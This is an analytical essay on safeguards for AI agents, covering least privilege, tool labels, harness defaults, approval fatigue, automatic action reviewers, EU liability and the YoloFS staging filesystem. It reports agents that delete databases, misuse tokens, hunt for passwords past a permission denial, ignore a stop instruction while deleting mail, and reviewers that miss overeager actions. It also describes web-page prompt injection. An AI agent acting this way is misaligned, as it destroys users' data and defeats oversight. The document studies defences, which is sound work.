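Heavy use of web servers by one agent can also reduce their total use. Eichmann's spider mapped about 36,000 web pages in February 1994 and found that 59% of documents had only one link leading to them. People looking for such a document had to browse through other pages, often more than once. A spider that visited each page once and shared its index could spare servers many of those visits, though Eichmann left open whether it would. He therefore wanted agents working for one person to consult existing indexes before searching the web themselves.

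He also expected agents to run up "substantial financial charges" for their operators when more services began charging for access. He thought limiting these charges would become critical, and placed the duty under vigilance because the user would not have anticipated the charges.

### When heavy use is worth paying for

Waste is easiest to see when two agents do equally well and one uses more resources. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each passed the tests in 58 of 63 runs, but the Opus runs cost $120 in total and had a median time of 9.7 minutes, while the Fable runs cost $75 and had a median time of 5.4 minutes.

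It is harder to judge whether extra spending is worthwhile when the results differ. Snorkel AI reports that Sonnet 4.6 cost $14.40 per task on the desktop tasks at medium effort and $22.30 at maximum effort. At maximum effort it completed nine tasks instead of ten, but its average partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%. Someone who can finish a half-done spreadsheet by hand may think the extra money well spent, but someone who needs a correct tax form will not.

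Judging an agent step by step can reveal waste that the final result doesn't show. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and lists actions that serve none of them as one way agents fail. This would catch an agent that keeps reopening the same menu. But if no subgoal calls for a backup, making one would also look irrelevant.

Most backups turn out to be unnecessary because most files survive, but a backup is valuable in the rare case when a file is lost. If a student would pay $5,000 to avoid losing a thesis, and a month's backup storage costs 70 cents, the backup is worth buying whenever the chance of losing the only copy that month is greater than about 1 in 7,000 (0.70 ÷ 5,000). The $5,000 and the chance of loss are both guesses, but even bad guesses would usually favour the backup. By the same calculation, a second copy of a cache that programs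 can rebuild in a minute is not worth paying for.

Programmers make a similar judgement about tests. A test may prevent a serious fault, but running it uses computing power, and an agent can fill a project with test files that nobody will maintain. For one programming benchmark, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to "avoid creating excessive test files" and to add one only if the project's conventions required it or no existing file was suitable. The instruction limits the number of files the agent leaves behind without limiting how much it tests.

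Automatic checks on an agent's actions also use computing power. On OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use, an automatic reviewer that can deny actions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misbehaviour from 22.0% to 4.3%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%. The same check prevents much less misbehaviour when the agent is already careful, though the computing power it uses may still be a small loss compared with that of one database.

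Today's agents seem to waste effort on some parts of a run and put too little into others. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour of four models and people verified the labels. GPT-5.5 retried repeatedly without progress in 61 of its own 108 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 98 of its runs. They also stopped too early, or wrongly declared the work finished, in 90 and 86 runs respectively. None of the models analysed spent as much as 7% of its effort on recovering from errors and repairing them.

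Lowering the budget alone could make matters worse, because the final check comes last and would be skipped first when money runs short. It would be better to cap repeated attempts at the same step and reserve money that the agent could spend only on backups and a final check.

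## Whether safeguards should grow with an agent's power

Reserving part of a budget for backups and a final check makes sense for almost any agent, because it takes few resources. Other safeguards cause delays or block useful work, so it is harder to say which agents need them. In 1994, Etzioni and Weld argued that all software tools need safety features, but that these matter more for more powerful tools. Even an ordinary Macintosh would not reformat its own startup disk. They compared the softbot, a software agent, to a table saw, which can slice through a tendon. They thought the softbot's greatest danger came from its ability to plan, which also made it useful.

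The comparisons don't prove the claim, but it has some support from three premises:

1. A more powerful agent finds more plans that reach a goal, and can carry out more of them.
2. People check fewer of its steps.
3. Their requests are no more complete than before.

If all three are true, a more powerful agent has more harmful plans to choose from, and a person is less likely to stop one in time. Unless the agent also becomes much better at avoiding such plans, stronger safeguards have to offset the added risk.

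The first premise is close to a definition of power. Usage data supports the second, since many people now run several agents at once on long tasks. The third is the weakest, because a user can now explain in a paragraph what wouldn't have fitted on the softbot's form, and the agent can look for clues in nearby files. But a paragraph about eight hours of work probably still omits more than a form about mailing some memos.

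### Skill, access, speed and possible loss

"Power" can mean planning skill, access rights, speed or the size of the largest possible loss, and these can vary separately. A highly capable agent with read-only access to one folder may misreport the folder's contents but can't delete them, while a ten-line script with administrator rights can erase the whole disk because of a stray space in a command.

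The largest possible loss depends on what an agent can access and what the user can recover. Suppose two agents can each delete everything in a folder. If one folder has an hourly backup that the agent can't reach, the user loses at most an hour's work. If the other folder holds the only copy of a thesis, the user could lose years of work. A backup therefore reduces the possible loss without reducing what the agent can do.

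The faster an agent acts, the more damage it can do before anyone reacts. If it deletes 50 files a second and the user stops it after 20 seconds, 1,000 files are gone. A limit of ten deletions a minute would reduce that to ten at most. But a rate limit would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database with a single request.

An agent that plans well makes fewer mistakes, but it is also better at getting past obstacles. A weak agent may stop when it gets a "permission denied" message, while a stronger one may search the disk for a password that works. This is a reason to enforce limits outside the model, where the agent can't get past them.

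Safeguards should depend mainly on an agent's access and the largest loss it could cause. People can estimate both before the agent starts, and together they limit how bad a mistake can be. Skill is harder to measure and changes with each new model. The Macintosh example fits this rule because the system blocked the command based on what it would destroy.

### Whether better agents need less protection

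The main objection is that better agents make fewer mistakes, so they should need fewer safeguards. But the expected number of harmful errors per day also depends on how much the agent does:

E = n × p

Here n is the number of actions per day and p is the chance that an action causes harm. Suppose an older agent takes 100 actions a day and causes harm in 1 of every 1,000. Its successor causes harm in only 1 of every 10,000, but people trust it with 5,000 actions a day.

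| Agent | Actions per day | Error rate | Expected errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Newer | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |

The newer agent has a tenth of the older agent's error rate but causes five times as many errors in total. Its error rate would have to fall to 1 in 50,000 to match the older agent's total.

A defender of the newer agent could reply that it also does 50 times as much work, so each job is safer than before. That is a good argument when mistakes are small or when a user's workload stays the same. It is less reassuring to someone with only one thesis, because the chance of losing it depends on the total number of risky actions.

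The expected loss also depends on the cost of each error. If the older agent could reach only a scratch folder and its average error cost $10, the expected loss was $1 a day. If the newer agent can also reach the user's accounts and its average error costs $200, the expected loss is $100 a day. The additional errors multiply the loss by five, and the wider access multiplies it by 20.

These numbers are invented, because no one can determine the real rates from public reports. In Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, the rate of overstepping fell by a factor of about 13 between two models. If the rate of everyday errors fell that much, the total number of errors would still fall if activity rose tenfold, but would increase if activity rose fiftyfold.

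Better evidence would come from random samples of ordinary runs by successive models with the same access. If total harm per user fell while use increased, the objection would be right, at least for that kind of work. The samples would have to be large. If each action independently has probability p of a harmful error, the chance of no such errors in N actions is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 50,000 therefore takes about 150,000 actions without a harmful error. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would reach that total in 30 days, but somebody would have to check every action for harm.

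### When users switch safeguards off

Another objection is that safeguards make a tool less useful, so people switch them off. Zhong and colleagues found that users had approved actions automatically in 80 of the 290 reports they studied. Sandboxes had blocked software tests, project builds and access to graphics processors. When a command fails in the sandbox, some harnesses offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox. The reports don't show how many users leave their safeguards on.

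A strict safeguard can prevent less harm than a mild one if enough users switch it off. Suppose a strict safeguard prevents 95% of harm when it is on, but only half of users keep it on. A milder one prevents 70%, and 90% of users keep it on. If users who disable a safeguard face similar risks to those who keep it, the strict safeguard prevents 47.5% of all harm and the milder one 63%. The strict one prevents even less if the users who disable it do the riskiest work.

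This is a good argument against safeguards that constantly interfere, but a weak one against safeguards in general. Few people want to erase the disk their computer is running from, so the Macintosh's refusal to do it hardly inconvenienced anyone. An agent's safeguards can work similarly if they allow routine edits and intervene only when a large loss is possible.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

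Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. An agent that renumbers pages, for instance, needs permission to read and edit one document, but not to delete the folder or send e-mail.

The rule is harder to apply when the agent chooses its actions as it works, because nobody can say in advance exactly what access a task like "fix the website" will require. Zhong and colleagues note that programs often read settings from the user's home folder, and that tools for installing software write to shared folders. Common isolation tools also make it hard to widen an agent's access while it runs. Docker and Bubblewrap set an agent's file access at startup, so widening it means setting up the environment again.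 Landlock, which is part of Linux, lets a running program add restrictions but not remove them.

Access to online services usually depends on tokens. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may have access. A modern token works much the same way, because the service typically checks the token but not why the agent has it. An agent can therefore misuse a token that its owner created for another purpose, as the PocketOS agent did.

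A company can limit which actions a token allows, which resources it works on and how long it lasts. A token for changing a web address shouldn't be able to delete a database, and one for a test project shouldn't work on the live project. A token that expires after an hour instead of a year is useless to an agent that finds it later. But an agent can delete a database within an hour, so limiting what a token can do usually matters more than limiting how long it lasts.

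Separating test and live systems, as Replit did after the Lemkin incident, lets an agent experiment on a copy, where mistakes do little damage. This protects the live system only if the test system doesn't contain a password for the live one. If the copy contains real customers' records, the agent can still leak them. Moving a tested change to the live system should require a credential the agent doesn't have.

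### Labels for destructive tools

A harness can treat risky tools more strictly if it knows which ones they are. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, has included labels for this purpose since March 2025. A tool's supplier can state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a label is missing, the harness should assume the riskier answer, such as that the tool is destructive.

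If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent chooses a tool labelled destructive, the harness can list the files and ask the user for approval before running the tool. It can let a tool labelled read-only run without asking. But many suppliers leave out the labels, and harnesses vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

Labels that describe what a tool does are only hints, and a dishonest supplier could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, warns against basing any decision about using a tool on labels from an untrusted source. The project recommends sandboxes or network controls where users need a guarantee.

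A label applied honestly can still be misleading. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and sending an e-mail or a payment arguably only adds something, though it may be impossible to undo. A label also covers a whole tool, so a tool that runs any shell command has to be labelled destructive even when the agent is only listing files. A harness that relied on the label would therefore interrupt the user constantly.

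The risk also depends on which tools an agent can combine. Searching a mailbox may be harmless by itself, but an agent that can also read web pages and send messages might follow an attacker's instruction on a page to forward private mail. The project is considering labels that would help a harness detect such combinations.

GitHub offers a stricter, optional read-only mode, but only about 17% of users have enabled it, so few benefit from it. Some of the others presumably need to make changes, so leaving it off isn't necessarily careless.

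### What six harnesses do by default

Zhong and colleagues compared the access policies, command filters and sandboxes of six harnesses. An access policy controls the harness's own tools for reading and editing files. A command filter checks each shell command's text against a list of patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or prompts the user.

| Harness | Policy on writing inside the project | Policy on files outside it | Default filter rules | Sandbox |
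|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, refuse to write | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Refuse | 122 | Optional |

"With fallback" means that the harness may offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox.

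The three harnesses that ask before writing to the project leave the sandbox optional. Codex and Cursor allow those writes without asking but turn the sandbox on. OpenCode also allows them, with no sandbox and only ten filter rules. Cursor's sandbox applies to shell commands, so it doesn't restrict Cursor's editing tools, which can also change files outside the project without asking.

The access policies distinguish files by location, not by how hard they would be to replace. A project folder with the only copy of a thesis gets the same protection as one full of test data. Claude Code and OpenCode let users write rules for particular paths, but they have to know which paths need them.

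Each protection has gaps. Access policies don't cover shell commands, a gap that contributed to 77 of the 290 reports. Filters contributed to 52, because they check a command's text while the agent may be able to get the same effect another way. Longer filters are unlikely to solve this, since Codex's already takes about 4,700 lines of code and Copilot's about 5,600. Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports. They block some legitimate work but leave the files inside them exposed.

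Saltzer and Schroeder advised basing access on permission rather than exclusion. A dangerous command left off a list of forbidden ones will run, and nobody may notice, whereas leaving a necessary file off a list of permitted ones stops the work, so the user finds out immediately. A sandbox that permits only listed folders is therefore safer when its list is incomplete than a filter that blocks known dangers, though it annoys people more.

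### Who pays for deleted files

Liability law could give companies a financial reason to build better safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a later correction applies the directive to products first sold or put into use on or after 9 December 2026.

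Destroyed or corrupted data counts as damage, but with large exceptions:

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Private files with no other copy | Covered, including the cost of recovery |
| Private files that the owner can restore free of charge | Not automatically a financial loss |
| Files used for work, even if also used privately | Not covered |
| A company's database | Not covered |
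| A leaked password | Not covered as destroyed data; data protection law may apply |
| Money lost with no other covered damage | Not covered |

Most of the incidents described earlier involved professional data, so even in Europe their victims couldn't have used these rules. Family photographs would qualify, but most of their value is sentimental, and compensation for that depends on national law. The directive normally wouldn't cover an unexpected bill for a rented machine, because that is a purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, similarly reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Victims may still have claims under contract law or other national rules.

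Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and expectations are higher for products that carry an especially high risk, such as life-sustaining medical devices. A court could hold an agent that can erase a whole disk to a similarly high standard. A warning alone can't make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

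The claimant normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, and the company can contest the presumption.

Liability is less clear when the user has switched off a safeguard. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user was partly at fault. But manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, and they know that people disable safeguards that keep interrupting them. A company whose sandbox was too irritating to use might therefore find it hard to put all the blame on the user.

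Claims will also depend on national legislation, which many countries were slow to pass. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Austria's justice ministry didn't publish its draft until 23 October, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) recorded no government bill after the consultation closed on 12 November. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

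### Standards that link safeguards to risk

Singapore's official guidance comes close to the rule proposed here. Its framework for AI agents, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends technical and other measures to organisations that use agents. IMDA, the government body that developed it, judges risk by factors such as the scope of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed and how independently the agent works. It advises organisations to set limits at the planning stage, for instance on an agent's access to tools and outside systems.

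The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support technical standards written by industry. In spring 2026, the law firm Pillsbury said the initiative was still in its early stages, and expected it to cover safeguards against misuse and against agents gaining more privileges than they should have.

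## Asking first, and stopping the user's own mistakes

When a harness can't tell whether a command is safe, it usually asks the user. Etzioni and Weld wanted the softbot to be "balanced", weighing the effort of finding something out for itself against the nuisance of asking.

One command could list every candidate for "Mitchell at CMU", so the softbot ran the search before asking the user anything. If the surname had been Satyanarayanan and only one person at CMU had it, there would have been no need to ask. If the user hadn't mentioned CMU, the softbot would have had to search the whole internet for Mitchells. It therefore estimated how much work a search would take before starting, and if the estimate was high, it asked for the person's workplace, city or field.

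Searching also leaves the user free to answer other questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies cases where one person divides their attention among several tasks, such as when a user runs three agents at once. An agent in such a case can also do other work while it waits for an answer.

### When a question is worth asking

The same trade-off applies when an agent needs permission. Suppose it is about to delete a folder. Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want the folder deleted, L the loss if the agent deletes it anyway, c the burden of asking, and q the chance that the user notices the problem when asked.

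If the agent deletes the folder without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the user pays c every time and still loses L whenever the deletion is unwanted and the user approves it anyway. Asking is better when c + (1 − q)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to:

q × p × L > c

The rule assumes that a user who notices the problem avoids the whole loss, and that users never reject an action they wanted.

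If an action has a 0.5% chance (p) of losing the user 40 hours of work (L), the expected loss is 12 minutes. A 30-second question is well worth asking if the user always notices the problem. If the user notices only 2% of the time, the question takes 30 seconds and prevents about 14 seconds of expected loss. It breaks even when the chance of noticing (q) is about 4%.

Whether an agent should ask first also depends on how easily the user can recover. If an action has a 1-in-200 chance of causing a 40-hour loss, and a backup cuts that loss to 10 minutes, the expected loss is only three seconds. The agent then shouldn't ask a question that takes 30 seconds to answer, even if the user is perfectly attentive.

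Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a similar rule into language-model agents. Their agent generates answers a user might give, estimates how much each would improve the result, and asks only if the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning test, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. When users could easily correct a finished answer, the agent often estimated that asking first would bring no benefit. Another language model simulated the users, so the experiment couldn't measure how real people's attention declines.

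### Approval fatigue

The more questions an agent asks, the less carefully the user may read each one. Of the 105 reports that Zhong and colleagues traced partly to the user, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved a prompt with too little information to judge the action (some involved both). A user who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains.

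Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and in August it reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if only one action in 200 is unwanted, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.5%. To measure how often users catch dangerous commands, somebody has to plant one and see who rejects it.

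Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when asked, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the expected loss from not asking is 12 minutes, a question saves about two minutes on average early on and 36 seconds later, barely more than the 30 seconds it takes. Fifty needless questions take 25 minutes of the user's time and also remove most of the value of the next question that matters.

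The testers had no files of their own at stake, and the company was arguing for replacing prompts. People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope actions. They had plain-language descriptions and few prompts, and the share of out-of-scope actions, more than a third, was presumably far higher than in ordinary use.

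Not everyone would call all seven harmful. In the same group, 88% approved calling the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% approved permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Yan also let some participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions as they came up. Standing rules can save attention only if people choose "allow" or "never". When asked about out-of-scope actions, these participants approved two thirds of them, and the experiment doesn't explain why they were so lenient.

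Software workers describe their habits more favourably than the planted command would suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 107 respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they became less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, so a prompt that makes the risk obvious may still get their attention.

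A careless click can also approve future actions. In a small study described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

Fatigue seems to build up over months too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22% less effort into comments. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. Some may have learned that the agents' work was better than they had feared.

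A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) suggests that asking users less often helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. One option is to ask about whole plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with. Approval of a plan also can't cover a deletion that the agent decides on later.

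The harness has to enforce the pause, whatever the question is about. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. OpenHands, the product that asks before continuing, had the lowest overall rate of overeager actions in Qu and colleagues' comparison.

### Automatic approval

Companies increasingly have a second language model, rather than the user, decide whether to approve an agent's actions. Claude Code used to ask the user by default. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which uses a second model instead, the default for new sessions on several plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan in more recent versions.

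In the design that Anthropic described in March, reading files and editing the project need no review. For most other actions, the second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders them. If the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user.

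Anthropic found that this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. With so few overeager cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the reviewer missed 81% of out-of-scope actions on tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits, partly because edits to project files skip the check.

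OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted somebody. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent found another way in four of the denied cases, so the user had to answer three questions. In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions.

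A rough calculation shows why companies prefer this to prompts. Suppose 50 of 10,000 actions are unwanted. A person who catches 13.6% of them stops about seven and spends more than eight hours answering prompts, at three seconds each. A reviewer with the error rates from March stops about 41 and wrongly blocks about 40 harmless actions, though in most of those cases the agent only has to try again. Anthropic found that its reviewer blocked 89% of the commands shown to the paid testers.

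Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the work, and a language model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who reads each command carefully may well do better than auto mode's reviewer.

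Automatic reviewers also have trouble judging requests that don't show what a command will do. For example, `make clean` runs instructions from a file the reviewer hasn't seen. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a reviewer a report of what each command had done in an isolated copy. On one benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks, compared with at least 14.8% under six existing systems. On another, where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. The reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions.

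Some people stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, interrupting it if something goes wrong. According to a summary of Anthropic's usage data posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers, new users approve all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can limit the damage from a slow mistake, but not from one that takes a single command.

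### Vigilance

These checks apply to the agent's actions, but vigilance, the fourth requirement in Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper, means blocking the user's own mistakes. Weld and Etzioni point out that computers already had a primitive form of it in the message "Do you really want to delete all your files?"

That message depends only on the command. It appears whether the files are irreplaceable or worthless, so people who see it repeatedly often learn to click "yes". A more useful version would appear only when the files had no backup, which requires knowing something about the user's situation.

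Weld and Etzioni suggested extending their two constraints with an extra term that specifies whose actions they cover. With "self" in that position, a constraint limits only the agent, as before. With the name of a colleague, Sam, it becomes:

dont-disturb(Sam, written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The agent must now try to stop Sam from deleting any file that isn't on tape. A restore constraint with Sam's name would make the agent clean up after Sam, for instance by recompressing files. Replacing Sam's name with "everyone" would extend either duty to all users. They didn't work out how the agent should intervene. If Sam types `rm paper.tex`, the agent could block the command, or it could copy the file to tape and let the deletion go ahead. Copying the file avoids interrupting Sam, but it would be wrong if Sam were deleting the file for privacy.

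They raised three objections to their own suggestion, and language models weaken some more than others.

The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might recompress files that Sam wants uncompressed, or tidy up while Sam is still working. This objection is weaker when the agent protects its own user, because a language model can often infer that user's purpose from their messages. It still applies to Sam, whose messages the agent usually can't see and perhaps shouldn't read.

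They also guessed that users would find vigilance "extremely annoying". Research on approval prompts bears this out for a closely related kind of interruption, and a more capable model doesn't remove the problem, because even a correct warning takes time to read. OpenAI wants its Codex code reviewer to report a possible bug only when the benefit outweighs the costs:

P(correct) × time saved − time to check − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

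Suppose a warning takes five minutes to check, saves the user 30 minutes if it is correct, and wastes another five if it is wrong. If the agent is 60% confident that the warning is correct, giving it saves the user 11 minutes on average, but at 20% confidence the user loses three. Even a correct warning may not be worth the interruption if it is about a typo in someone's private notes.

Finally, an agent with incomplete information might neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for danger. This is less of a problem now, at least for limited duties, because a harness can wait for a deletion command before running a check, much as auto mode checks an agent's actions with little extra computing. The problem remains for an agent told to protect everyone from everything. Even if constant watching took little computing, Sam might reasonably object to an agent that inspected every command.

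### Asking, refusing and warning

When an agent asks first, it waits for the user's decision. When it refuses, it does not act, whatever the user says. The 1994 planner refused when it could find no safe plan. When an agent warns, it describes the likely consequence and leaves the action to the user.

The rule for asking extends to refusal. Let B be the value of the action if the user does want it. Refusing costs (1 − p)B on average, because the user loses that value whenever the action was welcome. With B at one hour, L at 40 hours and c at 30 seconds, the expected costs are:

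| Chance the action is unwanted | Chance the user notices | Act | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13.6% | 12 min | 10.9 min | 59.7 min |
| 20% | 13.6% | 480 min | 415 min | 48 min |
| 20% | 95% | 480 min | 24.5 min | 48 min |

Refusing is best in the middle row, where the action is risky and the user will probably approve it without reading the prompt. If the user is attentive, asking is better at the same level of risk.

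When an engineer told an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent should have asked first, because only the engineer knew whether this included branches on the shared server. A question that named the branches would have settled this in seconds.

An agent should refuse a request to delete a colleague's dataset from a shared disk. Asking the user to confirm wouldn't help, because the user has no right to approve the deletion. Anthropic has a similar category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to outside services. Its reviewer is designed never to approve these actions, so a user who insists must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

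If a user wants to wipe their own laptop before selling it, and the agent notices that one folder has no other copy, it should warn the user before the wipe begins. Blocking the wipe, as the 1994 definition of vigilance requires, would go too far, because the folder may be what the user wants to keep from the buyer.

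## Previewing and undoing an agent's changes

Asking, refusing and warning all require somebody to judge an action before it happens, which is hard when a command such as `python3 setup.py` shows little about what it will do. The alternative is to let the agent run the command without making its changes final, then inspect the result and decide whether to keep it.

### One file, two commands

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the 40 recipes in recipes.txt and remove the duplicates. Under staging, the system keeps the agent's changes separate from the real file until the user accepts them. After the agent sorts the recipes, it sees a sorted file, but the file on disk is still unsorted. The system then takes a snapshot, which records the staged state at that moment.

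The agent's second command has a bug and removes 25 recipes, only three of which were duplicates. A rollback restores the staged file from the snapshot, so the agent keeps the sorting and can try the second command again. When the user is satisfied, a commit replaces the real file with the staged one. If the user rejects the changes, the real file stays as it was.

A user can catch the error from a list of changes without predicting what the faulty command would do. The user still has to recognise a bad result, but 22 missing recipes are easier to spot in the list than in the command that removed them.

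### How YoloFS works

YoloFS, the Linux filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built after their study of 290 reports, works this way. It sits between the agent and the real files, and every command the agent runs goes through it. In one of their examples, an agent builds a program that depends on a malicious component:

1. The agent starts the build without asking anyone.
2. Whenever the build changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store. It keeps a table of which version the agent should see at each path, so the agent's view is up to date while the originals stay untouched. Renaming a file changes only the table, so even a huge file needs no copying.
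3. The malicious component tries to read the user's SSH key. No rollback can undo a read, so YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user about that particular file. If the user doesn't answer in time, it refuses. The user can also set a lasting rule for a file or folder.
4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed, deleted or renamed, along with any access it blocked. The agent notices the attempt on the key, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different component.
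5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit its own work or change the access rules.

Returning to a snapshot doesn't erase the changes made after it, so the agent can restore the state it left if going back was a mistake.

### Where older tools fall short

Git tracks only some of an agent's changes. Extending it to every file the agent can reach would be slow, because Git has to scan folders for changes and store a copy of each changed file.

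Versioning filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs keep earlier states of a folder or a whole disk, but they don't separate the agent's changes from the user's. If an agent damages a folder at 2:10 and the user keeps writing in it until 2:30, restoring the 2:00 snapshot also discards the user's half hour of work. These systems also need a disk in their own format, so many users would first have to move their files.

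Layered filesystems such as OverlayFS put a writable layer over read-only originals, which gives a basic form of staging. But renaming a file usually means copying it, and a single layer mixes the effects of every command. Adding a new layer after each command would separate those effects, but the computer may then have to search the whole stack to find a file. In Zhong and colleagues' test, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots, while YoloFS handled hundreds without slowing down.

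### What 11 tasks can support

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging script deleted the source code it had packaged. Some commands ran a script that the agent could easily read, while in others the damage was hidden behind several scripts or in a compiled program.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks. In the other, it inspected the program's contents and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. After one command that was supposed to check code for errors, it saw that two files were missing, judged this unusual for such a tool, and undid the changes.

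In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project and then deleted the original folder, which the agent took to be normal. The other two overwrote settings files. All these changes remained staged, so a user could still have rejected them.

The real files survived in all 11 tasks because the design protects them, and a few tests are enough to show that the design works. Measuring how often agents catch damage requires much more evidence. They caught it in 8 of the 11 tasks (73%), but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 94%. The researchers also invented the tasks and deliberately limited each project to 10–41 lines of code so that the agent could inspect it easily. A missing file is much harder to notice when a legitimate build changes hundreds of others.

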